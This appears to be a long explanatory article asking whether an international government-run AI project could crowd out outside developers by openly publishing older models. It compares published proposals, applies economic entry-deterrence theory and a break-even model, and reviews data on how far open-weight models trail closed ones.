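# Could an international joint AI project crowd out outside developers by releasing its older models openly?

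## What is the strategy, and has anyone proposed it?

An international joint AI project is a proposed institution in which several governments would own and oversee the development of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), pooling money, computing hardware and researchers now split among companies and countries. No such project exists as of October 2026. Researchers have published designs for one since at least 2023. Most did so because they expect a single developer under public control to take more time over safety than companies racing each other would.

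A joint project would still have competitors. Here, "outsider" means any developer, private or state-backed, that trains advanced models outside the project. Outsiders who publish their models for free download pose a particular difficulty, because those models become available to everyone. The project could respond by publishing models of its own, either older ones or ones that have passed safety tests, so that outsiders lose the customers, money and staff they need to keep up. This would be a form of crowding out, in which one supplier's offer makes it unprofitable or pointless for others to supply the same thing. There is no joint project to observe, so the evidence on whether this would work is indirect and comes from AI companies' releases, earlier joint projects in other technologies, and economic theory.

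### Weights, hosted access and the frontier

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mainly of its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, produces a base model. Later stages adapt the base model to follow instructions, write software or refuse harmful requests. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, and it moves quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that models which had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

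A model's owner can offer hosted access, keeping the model on its own servers and answering users' requests from there. The owner then sees the requests, sets the price, can refuse some users or questions, and can withdraw the model. Alternatively, the owner can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* places these open-weight models between closed systems and fully open-source ones, whose developers also disclose the training data and training code.

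Publishing weights is irreversible. An industry letter defending open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Others can also remove a model's safeguards after release. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that a developer can train a model not to hack, but anyone can then download it and retrain it to hack. The letter's signatories still oppose banning open weights, arguing that defenders against AI-equipped attackers need models of comparable ability and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

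Hosted access also lets a model's abilities spread to competitors, though more slowly. A competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a technique known as distillation, which cheaply copies part of the original's ability. Ho and colleagues list this sort of imitation among the reasons a shared international project could find it hard to spread benefits without also spreading dangerous technology.

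### What outsiders take away from the project

A lead would mainly give a joint project more freedom to choose how it develops and uses AI. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that even a short-term monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be worth having. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. A developer without close rivals could slow down during the most dangerous period, and MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time "could be hugely valuable". Such a developer could also speed up the less dangerous uses of AI, ban the worst ones, and protect its weights from theft more easily.

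If the newest model from the closest open-weight outsider trails the frontier by *m* months (the outsider's lag), the project can withhold a new capability for about *m* months. After that the capability is on the internet, and holding it back longer changes little, even if there is only one such outsider. A rival that offers only hosted access also shrinks the project's lead, but it can still screen its users, and its government can still order it to stop.

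Estimates of *m* have to be based on today's companies, and they measure slightly different things. Astral Codex Ten puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight one, a gap it says has held for several years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes a guess that American models lead Chinese ones by perhaps eight months. Stanford HAI's *Open-weight models aren't enough* (2026) reports that the performance gap between the two countries had narrowed to a few percentage points by 2025, and that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was among those that narrowed it further in 2026. A joint project might do better than any of these companies. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is decisively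 ahead.

The problem could be smaller than these figures suggest, partly because open-weight developers may choose to stop releasing their weights. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* notes that Kimi K3's maker admits the model is behind the frontier, so publishing it carried few risks and brought China geopolitical benefits. Once Chinese models become dangerous, which Transformer expected within about six months, Beijing would have much the same reasons as Washington to keep them closed.

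The other reason is that followers depend on leaders. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who helped write the US–China proposal, said that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, an outsider's lag depends partly on what the leader does. A joint project that slowed down and kept its work to itself would slow its followers to some extent, even without releasing any models. Publishing a model would also give those followers something more to build on.

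### The chain of steps

The crowding-out strategy is a causal chain, and it is easier to assess with the links laid out separately.

1. The project publishes the weights of a model that it built some months before and has tested. Its member governments might refuse. They would be giving away something they had paid for, and they might disagree about whether the model is safe.
2. Users adopt the free model in place of an outsider's. They might not, if it is too weak for the work they need done, if they prefer a hosted service to running a model themselves, or if they distrust the governments behind it.
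3. Outsiders lose revenue. This step has no force against an outsider that never lived on revenue from its models, such as a laboratory on a state budget or a chip maker that gives models away to sell hardware.
4. Investors withdraw and researchers leave. Investors might instead treat the free model as competition for old products only and keep paying for the next one. Governments might replace the lost money.
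5. Outsiders give up frontier training. They stop pretraining large models of their own and build products on the project's model. They might equally take the free model as a starting point, save the cost of pretraining, and put the savings into catching up.
6. The project's lead lengthens. It does so only if the outsiders who gave up were the ones setting the pace.

Suppose, for example, that three open-weight outsiders trail the frontier by 6, 9 and 15 months. The project can withhold a capability for six months before one of them matches it. That limit rises to nine months if the 6-month outsider goes bankrupt, but doesn't change if only the 9-month outsider does. The strategy therefore has to work against the strongest and best-funded competitor, which is presumably the one best able to survive it.

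Even if each step is plausible, the outcome may not be likely. If, for illustration, each of the six steps had an 80% chance of working once the previous steps had worked, the whole chain would work about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). At 90% per step, it would work about 53% of the time. Nobody has estimated the real probabilities, and in practice most of these steps would succeed or fail by degrees. For example, an outsider might lose a third of its customers and train a somewhat smaller model, and the project's lead would grow by a few weeks.

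Timing creates a further difficulty. Let the release lag, *L*, be the number of months between the project reaching a capability and publishing a model that has it. The public then gets each capability after *L* or *m* months, whichever is shorter. Suppose *m* is six. If the project publishes after twelve months, its free model is always six months behind the outsider's best, and it competes mainly for users who do not need the newest model. If it publishes after three months, its free model is three months ahead of the outsider's best, which is a serious commercial threat, but every capability also reaches the public three months sooner than it would have if the project had done nothing.

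The strongest version of the strategy therefore begins by giving away part of the lead it is supposed to protect. The project would have to regain that lead later by withholding capabilities for longer once outside developers had left the market. But slowing its releases would reopen the market to them. Returning might not be expensive, since Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A former competitor that still had its staff and hardware could come back between releases, so the project might have to keep publishing at short intervals indefinitely.

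A variant avoids part of this trade-off by choosing which models to release by capability instead of age. The project would publish fairly recent models that are useful for ordinary work but poor at dangerous tasks, and would offer the rest only through its servers or keep them internal. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends roughly this kind of tiered scheme for developers in general, with openness depending on demonstrated safety and credible threats of misuse. The variant works only if developers can separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones and the separation holds after other people modify the model.

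### What the proposals contain

The published designs differ in who may join, in what happens to developers who stay out, and in what the project would release.

The most restrictive proposal for an international AI project is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would outlaw everyone else's large training runs. The Frontier AI Collaborative, one of four institutions that Ho and colleagues describe, is closer to a development agency. MacAskill models his proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in the 1960s.

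Writers on the subject often mention the other two designs alongside joint projects, though neither is one in the strict sense. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a long scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, concerns an alliance of companies with no governments in charge.

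| Proposal | Members | Outsiders | Release of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | States that sign a treaty, with membership open to all | Illegal above a limit on training compute; no AI chip exports to states that do not sign | Results go to members after safety checks; no clause on publishing weights |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | A partnership of governments and companies | No ban; access could reward countries that accept stricter rules | Distributes models, with controls on the movement of weights |
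| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founding countries; other countries and very large companies can buy in | Countries that refrain from frontier training share in the benefits; the rest lose AI trade | Cheap, restricted hosted access for countries in good standing; publishing weights needs a two-thirds vote |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The United States, China and other governments in a "Consortium"; companies still build the models | Governments monitor computing hardware to expose covert projects | Public models should be poor at AI research; no further advanced open weights |
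| Open-model consortium (Interconnects) | Companies | No restrictions | Open models for use across industry |

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both use bans to deal with outsiders. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic unit of computation, and would have cloud-computing companies refuse larger jobs. Forethought's draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher, and lets members exceed it with the project's approval and oversight. If these bans held everywhere, the project would not need to crowd anyone out.

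The strategy matters where a moratorium or a limit on computation would not hold. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address whether a worldwide moratorium is politically feasible. They also expect that a limit on computation may become unworkable as capable models get smaller and cheaper to train, and they propose to keep lowering it. Crowding out would be a way to put pressure on developers that the law cannot reach or that have learned to stay below the limit.

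Hausenloy and colleagues' comments on release suggest that they would not favor open weights. They expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. MAGIC could share such results with another country at little or no extra expense, to encourage it to join. But they want MAGIC to vet its research before showing it even to scientists from member states. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability out of a smaller model, outsiders could apply the method to the largest models and make those much stronger. The same worry would apply to any published model from which outsiders could learn how it was trained.

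Forethought's note has the most specific release clause of any of these designs. MacAskill lists publishing the weights as a "major decision", which requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty in his appendix mentions only the two-thirds of votes. Votes follow ownership shares, of which the United States holds 52%, the other founders 15% and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% goes on sale in stages, and companies that buy part of it get no vote. Until other countries buy some of that 23%, the United States would hold at least 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It could then publish the project's weights alone under the treaty text, but under the main proposal it would also need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders.

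MacAskill gives no reason why the project might want to publish weights, and other parts of his design weigh against it. The treaty's preamble calls for "secure" models, which it defines partly as models that nobody can realistically alter into unsafe ones. No one currently knows how to guarantee this for weights that strangers can retrain. MacAskill also wants very strong information security, so that non-member states cannot steal the project's weights and unsafely build more advanced systems from them. Publishing an older model would give outsiders a weaker form of the same advantage.

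### How close anyone has come

No published proposal appears to set out the whole strategy of a joint project releasing models to drive outsiders out of frontier development, but several contain part of it.

The part of the strategy proposed most often is offering access to models as an inducement. Ho and colleagues suggest, as one of their more speculative ideas, that countries could earn access to the Collaborative's safe technology by agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or to limit its military use. Intelsat for AGI would give countries that refrain from frontier training cheap hosted access, a share of profits and the right to trade in AI products. The aim is close to crowding out, since a country that can use good models at a low price has less reason to build its own. But publishing weights is in some tension with this approach. Hosted access works as an inducement because the project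 can withdraw it from a country that breaks the rules. Published weights are available to every country, including those that refused the bargain, so each model the project published would weaken the reward for complying.

Plan A has the clearest rule about what the public should get, although its wording here comes from a second-hand source. According to the critique *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the scenario specifies that "AIs that are released publicly by the Consortium should be bad at AI research". This resembles the capability-sorted variant of crowding out, in which the public gets useful models that do little to help a rival build better ones. But the critique also reports that Plan A would ban any further advanced open-weight models, so these releases would presumably be hosted.

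Plan A calls for companies in several countries to advance slowly and in view of one another, rather than for a single developer to stay in front. It would make research public to achieve this. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". This openness is meant to slow the race, and the plan accepts that it would also make it easier for participants to catch up with one another.

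The ban on open weights may not be essential to the plan. Replying to the critique, one of the plan's authors wrote that Plan A "would still work OK without the open-weights ban" and would be better than the alternatives proposed so far. Another participant objected that terrorists would then use open models to engineer pandemics. The author conceded that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that the scenario's programme of strengthening defences in the early 2030s would prevent the worst outcomes for long enough. This is a large concession, but it was made in a comment thread and shouldn't be read as the whole group's considered position. It does suggest that people who have thought in detail about an international agreement disagree less about whether open weights are dangerous than about how much danger a well-prepared world could withstand.

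Plan A also endorses the economic mechanism behind crowding out, but for research findings rather than models. If every company must publish its methods, no company gains much from paying for new ones, and spending on better algorithms falls. Plan A counts this as an advantage because it prefers progress to come from larger training runs, which governments can monitor. One reader of the plan suggested that a duty to publish weights might also reduce investment, and that this would be good, but still leaned against the idea because users can easily strip the safeguards from a published model. The reader's suggestion is the closest that discussion of these proposals comes to the crowding-out argument. However, the duty would fall on all developers, whereas a joint project using the crowding-out strategy would publish its own models voluntarily.

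Lambert's consortium would use the mechanism for the opposite purpose. He expects that companies will eventually share the cost of a foundational set of open models for all of industry, and he regards Nvidia's Nemotron coalition as an attempt by one wealthy company to start something similar alone. Companies that pool their costs want the models as an input to other business, so a free rival from a joint project would not necessarily reduce their sales. They might stop paying for their own models, unless they were unwilling to depend on ones that a group of governments could stop publishing.

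Some American critics already accuse Chinese developers of crowding out competitors with free open-weight releases. They call this dumping, the trade-law term for selling abroad below a fair price to the injury of local producers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this claim "nearly defeats itself". Predatory pricing normally requires a plausible way to recover the initial losses once competitors have weakened, and it is hard to see how a laboratory that gives its models away could later raise prices enough to do so.

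This is a reasonable objection to the dumping claim, but unlike a company using predatory pricing, a joint project would not need to recover its losses. It would gain extra months to test a dangerous system before anyone else had one, and member governments might consider that worth a permanent loss on every model they published.

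## When does a free model make a rival's model unprofitable?

A joint project may be able to afford a permanent loss on its published models, but that alone won't deter outside developers. An outsider will normally train a new model if it expects to recover the cost, so the project's releases must either reduce the income the outsider expects or give it a better use for its money. Economists have studied both possibilities in work on how established firms keep newcomers out of a market.

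### Low prices and commitment

In the 1950s the economist Joe Bain developed the idea of limit pricing, in which an established firm charges less than the most profitable price to make its market look unattractive to newcomers. But a newcomer's profits depend on the price after it enters, and the established firm can choose a new price by then. *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that a rational newcomer with complete information would therefore ignore the earlier price, so the established firm would gain nothing by keeping it low.

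Low prices can still matter if the established firm knows something that the newcomer does not, such as its own costs. A low price is then some evidence that the firm produces cheaply and would be a tough competitor, though newcomers allow for the possibility of a bluff. Roberts and Milgrom found that entry could be less likely, equally likely, or more likely than under complete information. A joint project would be in a similar position, because outsiders could not see its unreleased models. A strong release might persuade them that the project was far ahead. But once they expected strong releases, a mediocre one would suggest that the project was in trouble.

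The project cannot take back published weights, so a published model stays free, which removes part of the problem that Roberts and Milgrom identified. However, an outsider that starts a training run today will compete with the models the project publishes next year, and last year's release does not guarantee those. To deter the outsider, the project has to convince it that more releases will follow on time. It has to do this before the outsider pays for training, because a developer that has already spent the money will sell its model for whatever it can get.

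### What a public owner changes

Under the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group* decision, a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing in the US must show that the defendant priced below cost and would probably recover its losses. John Kirkwood, in Antitrust Chronicle's *Predatory Pricing* (2022), observes that no US predatory pricing case has produced an injunction or triple damages for over a generation. He thinks courts should drop one of the two requirements.

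Sappington and Sidak, in *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises*, find that because public enterprises have aims besides profit, they may have stronger incentives than private firms to price below marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), raise rivals' costs and put up barriers to entry. A Hoover Institution volume that includes their work explains that state-owned firms also care about the size of their operations, which makes them more willing to sell below cost even if they have no wish to harm a competitor. According to *Competition Law for State-Owned Enterprises*, lawyers generally think that the US Constitution shields much of this behaviour from antitrust claims. That immunity grew out of cases about American states, so it would not automatically extend to an enterprise owned by several national governments.

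The losses might also be smaller than the comparison with predatory pricing suggests. The project would have trained its models anyway, and an extra download costs almost nothing. When it publishes an older model, it mainly gives up the income it could have earned by selling hosted access to that model.

A publicly owned project would still face some of the difficulties of a predatory private firm. Its longer lead would last only while competitors stay out, as would the firm's higher prices.

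### Sharing technology to discourage research

Limit pricing concerns sales, whereas the joint project wants to stop outsiders from doing research. The closest match in economic theory is therefore Gallini's (1984) argument about licensing in *Deterrence by market sharing*. An established firm may license its technology to a potential rival so that the rival has less reason to develop its own, possibly better, technology.

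Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider could spend $200 million training a model and earn $280 million from it, a profit of $80 million. If it could instead earn $120 million by building its products on a free model, with no training cost, then training its own model would add only $160 million of income for $200 million of expense. A free model can therefore deter a developer from training even if it leaves enough customers for the developer's own model to make a profit.

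Gallini's licensor chooses the licensee, collects payment and sets conditions, and the size of the royalty affects how hard the licensee can compete. A joint project that publishes weights would have less control, because anyone can download them, including a developer that intends to continue its own research. Hosted access is closer to Gallini's licence because the project can withdraw it. Even with a contract, licensing can either reduce or increase research. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, found that licensing can help firms avoid wasteful research spending, but that in a market of two firms the option to license encourages research under some starting conditions.

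### Giving models away to sell something else

Companies often give software away to attract users to another product they sell. For an AI company, the paid product could be hosting, technical support, advertising, cloud computing or chips. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated how far such motives explain developers' choices, using data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Immediate benefits covered less than half of what openness cost the developers. Jamison and Yu attribute the rest to longer-term gains, because people who adapt an open model produce knowledge its owner can use to improve the next one. They describe these estimates as preliminary.

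In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj describe something close to the crowding-out strategy, but carried out by a private company. They argue that control over computing power and data will concentrate the AI industry in a few companies, and that the best hope for a lively open ecosystem may be a "rogue" technology giant that uses openness against the other large companies. They had Meta in mind and doubted that it would keep this up. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, according to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*.

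A company that sells access to its models loses customers to a free equivalent, but a company that sells chips or cloud computing benefits from good free models no matter who trained them, because they increase demand for its products. If the joint project released such models, a chip or cloud company might stop training its own. It would probably continue if it wanted models that ran especially well on its own hardware, or if it did not trust the project to keep publishing.

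### Formal models of open and closed AI

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models a technology firm that observes the quality of an existing free model and decides whether to develop a better one. Software companies then choose between the free model and the firm's paid one. Demand for the paid model rises with its lead in quality, and at equal quality nobody pays for it. In Habibi's simulations, the value of developing a new model generally falls as the free model improves. Small and large firms both find development worthwhile when the free model is poor, but only the larger firms still do once the free model is good.

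Habibi measures a firm's size by the share of AI-compatible software it owns, so a "larger" firm is one that can use a new model throughout its own products. Crowding out would therefore work best against small developers that depend on selling access to their models, and least well against companies such as Google or Microsoft. The result also depends on the assumption that the cost of developing a model rises in proportion to the quality of the free one, so some of the decline in the value of development comes from higher costs rather than lost customers. Habibi chose the other parameters for illustration and does not claim that they are realistic.

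The same model implies that a strong free release can lead a firm that already has an AI model to publish it instead of selling access. The income from selling access falls when the best free alternative improves, while the benefit of publishing does not change. This fits Habibi's data on actual releases, in which a lead ten points larger over the best open model, on a common benchmark scored out of 100, went with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer published its model. By shrinking outsiders' leads, the project might turn some hosted competitors into open-weight ones, which do more to erode the project's own lead.

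A release of free weights combines a low price with technical openness, which Xu and colleagues treat separately. In their economic model, an established developer sells an AI model to a company that adapts it for end users, and a newcomer later offers a competing one. In one extension, the newcomer must pay a fixed cost to enter. If the established developer commits to a low fee, the newcomer may expect to lose the customer and stay out. The commitment has to be binding, because the established developer would otherwise raise its fee once the newcomer had stayed out. At a fee of zero the newcomer never enters, because Xu and colleagues assume that it would charge the same fee and so earn nothing.

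In this model, openness instead makes entry more profitable for a competitor. If the first developer publishes its configurations and adaptation tools, the customer can reuse much of that work when it switches to the competitor. With one set of parameter values, the competitor's maximum earnings before its entry cost rise from about 2.8 units if the first developer discloses nothing to about 7.0 if it discloses everything. A developer that wanted to deter entry would therefore disclose less.

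It isn't clear which effect would be larger for a joint project. The effect of the zero price dominates in Xu and colleagues' model only because the newcomer cannot charge more than the low fee. They also assume the competing AI models are about equally capable. The outsiders of most concern to a joint project would have a better model than the free one, and could charge for it until the project openly released one as good.

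### A break-even condition

The length of that interval is the thing the project would control, and a simple calculation shows how it matters. Let *C* be what an outsider spends on training a model that matches the project's after *m* months. If the release lag *L* is greater than *m*, the outsider has *L* − *m* months in which its model has no free equal. Let *r* be its monthly revenue during that window, after the cost of running the model for customers, and let *S* be any subsidy it receives. Assume for now that its income stops when the free equal appears. The outsider recovers its costs if

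*r*(*L* − *m*) + *S* ≥ *C*.

The break-even lag, *L*\*, is the release lag at which the two sides are equal:

*L*\* = *m* + (*C* − *S*)/*r*.

The outsider's model is profitable only if the project publishes later than *L*\*. When *L* is less than *m*, the outsider has no time to earn revenue, and only a subsidy as large as the whole training cost would keep it going.

For example, suppose that the outsider trails by four months, training costs $200 million, revenue is $25 million a month and there is no subsidy. The outsider needs eight months of sales to pay for training, so *L*\* is 4 + 8 = 12 months. If the project published after ten months, the outsider would have taken in $150 million and lost $50 million. If it published after 15 months, the outsider would have taken in $275 million and made a $75 million profit. These numbers are illustrative.

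Without a subsidy, the result depends on the outsider's lag and on *C*/*r*, the number of months of sales needed to pay for training. The table gives *L*\* in months for an outsider that trails by four months.

| Training cost | Revenue of $12.5 million a month | Revenue of $25 million a month | Revenue of $50 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| $200 million | 20 | 12 | 8 |
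| $400 million | 36 | 20 | 12 |

A higher training cost makes the outsider easier to deter and lets the project wait longer before publishing, while higher revenue has the opposite effect. If both double, nothing changes, so growth in the AI market helps the project only if training costs grow faster than outsiders' revenue. The outsiders that the project most needs to stop tend to have short lags and many customers, which both reduce *L*\*. If an outsider earned $50 million a month from a model that cost $200 million to train, the project would have to publish within four months of the outsider's launch.

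By Gallini's argument, the outsider should also consider the profit it could make by building on the free model instead. If that profit were $50 million, the outsider's own model would have to earn $250 million to be the better choice, and *L*\* would rise from 12 to 14 months. In practice, this alternative would be worth less the older the free model was.

The outsider also has to decide before it knows the release date. Suppose it thinks the project is equally likely to publish in month 2 or month 20. A release known to be coming in month 11, the average, would deter it. But an early release can only reduce its window to zero, while a late one gives it 16 months, so its expected window is eight months, just enough to break even. An irregular release schedule would therefore deter less than a regular one with the same average lag, unless the outsider's investors were very averse to risk.

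### Models that lose money and developers that continue

The condition shows whether a model pays for itself, but AI companies have kept operating after releasing models that did not. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated OpenAI's finances for the four months in late 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing cost of serving users was about $4 billion, which left about $500 million a month. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Recovering that sum would have taken about ten months, but GPT-5 was its main model for only four.

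These figures cover all of OpenAI's products, and there is no clean way to decide which research spending belongs to GPT-5. Still, they show why *r* has to exclude the cost of serving customers. If *r* were total revenue, $1.5 billion a month, GPT-5 would seem to recover the same $5 billion in little more than three months and would look profitable.

No free model caused this shortfall. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. If paid competitors end a model's useful life before it recovers its cost, a free release months later doesn't affect whether it recovers that cost. OpenAI kept training new models despite the shortfall, and Sevilla and colleagues give several reasons why investors might accept this. A model that loses money can still attract customers and help to raise funds, and some of the research behind it carries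 over to its successor. Investors in fast-growing companies also expect early losses. Uber, for example, accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year.

In the break-even condition, money from investors betting on the next generation works like a subsidy. If they value the outsider's chance at that generation at $100 million, *L*\* in the base example falls from 12 months to eight. If they value it at $200 million or more, no release lag longer than the outsider's own lag will make the outsider stop. To deter such a developer, the project would have to convince the outsider's investors that each of its future models will also face an equally capable free model before it has paid for itself. A single release is unlikely to do that, though a record of regular releases might.

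### Income that outlasts a free equivalent

The simple condition is a better fit for a developer that sells hosted access than for one that publishes its weights. An open-weight developer's model is free from the day of its release, so the developer never has a window in which users must pay for the model itself. It earns money from hosting the model, supporting business customers or selling something else, and other companies can host the same weights in competition with it. Its *r* is probably lower, but its income may not end when the project publishes an equally good model.

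Hosted developers would keep some income too, partly because a free model still costs money to run. Li and Hu write that companies using a closed model pay for it continually, while those running an open one need expensive hardware and may fall behind the latest advances. Customers may also prefer a supplier they consider safe or reliable, although Nagle, in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, lists how organisations weigh such qualities as an open research question. In Xu and colleagues' model, a customer that has worked with one developer's model learns how to adapt it, which makes switching less attractive. But within the range they study, the developer has to match the newcomer's price to keep the customer. Against a free model, it could therefore keep its customers and still lose most of its income.

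Suppose that the outsider earns *h* a month after the free equal appears, and that its model stays on sale for *T* months in total. The break-even lag becomes

*L*\* = *m* + (*C* − *S* − *hT*)/(*r* − *h*).

In the base example, with *h* at $5 million and *T* at 18 months, *L*\* falls from 12 months to 9.5. If *h* were a little over $11 million, less than half of the original revenue, the outsider would cover its training cost even if an equally good free model existed from the start, so no release date would make its model unprofitable.

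Specialised models have a similar effect. A free general-purpose model may match an outsider's on average but be worse at writing software or reading medical scans, so the outsider's window never closes for customers who need those things. Sevilla and colleagues note that companies have already begun to specialise, as Anthropic has in coding. The size of *h* therefore depends on how many customers an older general model would satisfy.

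### Several outsiders in one market

The calculation so far assumes a single outsider. If two equally capable outsiders split the same $25 million a month, each earns $12.5 million and has a break-even lag of 20 months. A crowded market is therefore easier to disrupt, and the project could apparently wait longer before publishing. Suppose it publishes after 15 months. Each outsider has then earned only $137.5 million towards its $200 million cost, and one of them gives up.

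The remaining outsider now has the whole market, however. If the project keeps the same schedule for its next release, that outsider earns $275 million and makes a profit. To remove both outsiders, the project would have to publish before month 12, the same deadline as if there had been only one outsider from the start. With a lag of 15 months, the project removes one of its two competitors, and its lead stays at four months.

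## How much demand would an older free model meet?

An older free model would suit some of an outside developer's customers much better than others, so the income that developer would keep depends on why its customers chose it. The free model would also compete with strong models that other developers already publish, and the joint project would gain customers only if its release offered something those models did not.

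### What customers want

Some customers mainly want a low price. The dating service Tinder's AI spending rose from an annual rate of $1 million in January to $10 million by July, according to Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull’AI open-weight*, which summarises Financial Times reporting from September 2026. Tinder's chief technology officer said that the leading closed models were already intelligent enough for 90% of its tasks, and that he might no longer need them if open-weight models caught up. Customers like Tinder gain little from the newest model, so a year-old model could still suit them.

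Others want to run a model on their own machines, often to keep control of their data. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, built an internal chat service on open-weight models and never puts customer data into closed outside models, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026). Any published model can meet this need if the customer has the hardware to run it. But the research institute Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). If the project published only its year-old flagship, people with ordinary computers would probably already have a model about as good and much easier to run. To serve them, the project would also have to publish small models.

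Many companies also want to adapt a model to their own work. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models, wants to reach 70% within a year, and trains these models further on its own data. Its chief data and AI officer said the adapted models equal or beat closed ones on some tasks. A lag matters less to such a company because part of the adapted model's ability comes from the company's own data.

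Independence can mean not relying on a particular company or a particular country. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, interviewed an executive at the software firm SmartBear who saw open-weight models as a way to avoid depending on an AI developer that might launch a competing product. Published weights deal with this worry while the customer is content with the version it has, but the customer would depend on the project for the next version. A customer that distrusts American or Chinese suppliers might prefer a model owned by several governments, or might distrust all of those governments.

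An older model cannot serve customers who want the best available performance, and these customers account for much of the spending. In a Capgemini survey of 500 executives at large companies, half said they would keep using closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the cost (Marchandon, *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*). The clearest case is programming, where Anthropic's closed models took more than 60% of spending for most of the period studied in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), although Anthropic's share had begun to slip by November 2025.

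### How far open models already trail

The project's release would have to compete with the best free model available at the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard tests into one score. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the gap.

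The average gap depends on what counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It treated an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule favors open models, because it counts them as level whenever the data cannot rule that out. When Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rose to six months.

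Epoch also measured the gap in points, which avoids this choice. Open models were 8 points behind on average (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, that gap equals a little over six months of progress, which is closer to the stricter test's result than to the headline figure.

Even six months may be too low an estimate of the gap. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. It also notes that closed developers do not always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because some hosting companies run open models in a degraded form, which would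 make the models look worse on private tests than they are.

It's unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed score on a set of graduate-level science questions in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. But Epoch AI estimated an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its later estimate. Epoch has more recently measured longer gaps on single skills, at about seven months for reading photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber tasks.

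An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the newest one. In June 2026, yaroslavvb used a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The newest closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and a customer choosing between the two in June would have cared about that nine-point difference.

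The longer the outsider's lag, the longer the joint project can wait before publishing a model. In the earlier break-even example, raising *m* from four months to six would let the project wait 14 months instead of 12. This assumes a single outsider and no other free competitor. If there are several, the project's model also has to be better than what the others give away.

### A six-month and a twelve-month lag in points

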